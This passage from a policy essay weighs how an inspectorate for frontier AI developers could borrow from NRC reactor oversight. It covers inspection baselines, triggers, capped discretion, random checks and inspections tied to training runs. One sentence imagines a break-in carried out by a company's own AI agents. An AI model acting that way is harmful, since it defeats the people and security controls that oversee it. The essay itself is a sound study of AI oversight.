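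An earlier objection in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) was that the baseline was meant to be the minimum, so it should not be reduced for plants that perform well. A trigger system depends on the baseline because inspectors have to find a problem before it can trigger anything. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell approved most of the changes but pointed out that the staff's comparison with 2000 was misleading because the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. He also cited a dissenting staff view that the changes could allow minor problems to grow unnoticed. He wanted the NRC to decide in advance what evidence would show that the cuts had done harm.

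The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that two resident inspectors will stay at each plant, but other independent checks are shrinking. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that, under changes commissioners approved in April, by 2028 operators will lead the mock attacks that test plant security while the NRC observes. The agency is also short of staff. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, according to the NRC, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs at the agency.

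Critics see political influence behind the changes. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) reports that the White House budget office can now review reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to decide on its own. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told her that the president's orders had in effect ended the agency's independence. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the cuts, saying that operators' security, radiation and emergency programmes were mature and produced few findings. Both could be right, since the safety record may justify fewer inspection hours, but an agency under political pressure may find it hard to restore them if the record worsens.

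### Four designs for AI

An AI inspectorate could combine rules and judgment in at least four ways.

| Design | Who or what decides on extra inspection | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rules | Nobody; the same formula applies to every licensee | Companies can check that they receive equal treatment | Inspectors cannot respond to new evidence |
| Published triggers | Listed events, such as a theft of model weights | Extra inspection is predictable and has a stated reason | Hidden or unfamiliar problems trigger nothing |
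| Expert discretion | Inspectors, case by case | Inspectors can use any evidence, including tips | Outsiders cannot easily detect bias or error |
| Common minimum, capped discretion and random checks | Inspectors within a limit, and a lottery | A wrong rating does limited damage | The minimum has to be high enough to detect violations |

Uniform rules worked well in the three-licensee example because the formula accounted for size, but they would work badly if a company employee came forward with credible evidence about A. If that evidence raised the chance that A is the violator to 90%, with 5% each for B and C, dividing inspection effort by size would still give a 70% chance of detection, while the 200, 60 and 40 split would give 83%.

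Published triggers would allow the inspectorate to respond to some evidence of this kind, but someone has to write them in advance. The NRC had decades of accidents and equipment failures to draw on. An AI inspectorate might list a break-in by a company's own agents only after one had happened. Companies could also change their behaviour to avoid a trigger, for example by splitting a training run into two that each fall below a compute threshold.

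Expert discretion would let inspectors act on evidence that nobody had foreseen. Its drawback is the one Bytchkov and Cooley described at the IAEA, where even the inspected state cannot read its own state-level approach. The NRC abandoned a system of graded judgment for similar reasons, although it published its results. Outsiders therefore need a way to check how inspectors use their discretion.

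Under the fourth design, the inspectorate could assign 240 of the 300 days in proportion to size, with 96 at A, 96 at B and 48 at C. It could add up to 30 days where it has a reason for concern and assign the last 30 as a single block to a licensee drawn by lot. If officials choose A for the added days, the overall chance of detection is 71% when the ratings in the table are right and 67% when they are wrong. Strong scaling gives the same 71% when they are right but only 55% when they are wrong. No licensee's chance of detection falls below about 62% under the fourth design.

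Compared with dividing inspections purely by size, the design gains one point when the ratings are right and loses three when they are wrong, so detection alone does not justify it in this example. One reason to accept that loss is that the design lets inspectors follow up evidence as it arrives. But the cap limits this when the evidence is very strong. Even with a 90% chance that A is the violator, the design has only a 73% chance of detecting the violation. The NRC's procedure for exceptions offers a possible solution. Inspectors could exceed the cap with written reasons, approval from a senior official, and notice to a governing board and the company. They would publish the reasons once secrecy was no longer needed.

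Random checks would also show whether the ratings work. If inspectors spend most of their time at the company they suspect, they will probably find most of their violations there, even if it is no worse than the others. Violations found on random visits are a fairer test. Johnson and colleagues could estimate what better targeting would achieve only because OSHA had assigned some inspections at random.

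### Which nuclear lessons carry over

The strongest reason to scale inspection to risk is a shortage of inspectors. The IAEA has more than 1,400 sites to cover, but an AI regime might begin with about six licensees, and two resident inspectors at each would make a staff of only 12. The case for scaling is weaker when a government can afford to place people permanently in every company. Shortages would return if the regime expanded to hundreds of smaller developers, or if inspectors needed specialists such as biologists at several companies at once.

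The common minimum should probably cover what inspectors would otherwise be likely to miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers host outside evaluators continuously. At a minimum, these evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the company's models behave as intended. They would have the same access as company staff doing similar work. They would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that companies would choose them unless a licensing law required otherwise.

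With so few licensees, an AI inspectorate could not rely on statistics to justify reducing its visits. The NRC based its case for cutting inspections on 25 years of data from roughly 100 reactors. An AI inspectorate that found nothing at six companies in three years would not know whether the companies were safe or its inspectors had missed something, and each company might have replaced its models several times in that time. A good record would therefore justify a smaller cut in inspections than it does for a reactor.

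The NRC publishes each reactor's column, and a poor one embarrasses the operator. A published rating could also hurt an AI company commercially, because competitors could show it to customers and investors. Officials would therefore face lobbying over every change. Keeping ratings secret would avoid this, but each company would then wonder whether its rivals were being inspected less. Companies accept limits partly because they assume inspectors are also checking their competitors, so cutting visits to one weakens the assurance of all the others. Under a high common minimum, each company would know the least inspection its rivals could receive, even if the reasons for extra visits stayed confidential for a time.

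The timetable is the part of nuclear oversight least suited to AI. The NRC reviews each reactor every quarter, and under its manual, real improvement at a badly performing plant is expected to take longer than several quarters. An AI developer that began a major training run every four months would begin three between yearly inspections. A rating that was accurate in January might describe a model the company had replaced by June.

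Inspectors could schedule some visits around events instead of the calendar. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that companies should first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get advance approval, as they would for a rocket launch. An inspectorate that received such notices could send people before a run started, whatever the company's record. Reduced inspection could also lapse after three months, or whenever the company began a new run or gave its agents wider permissions, so officials would have to justify each renewal with current evidence.
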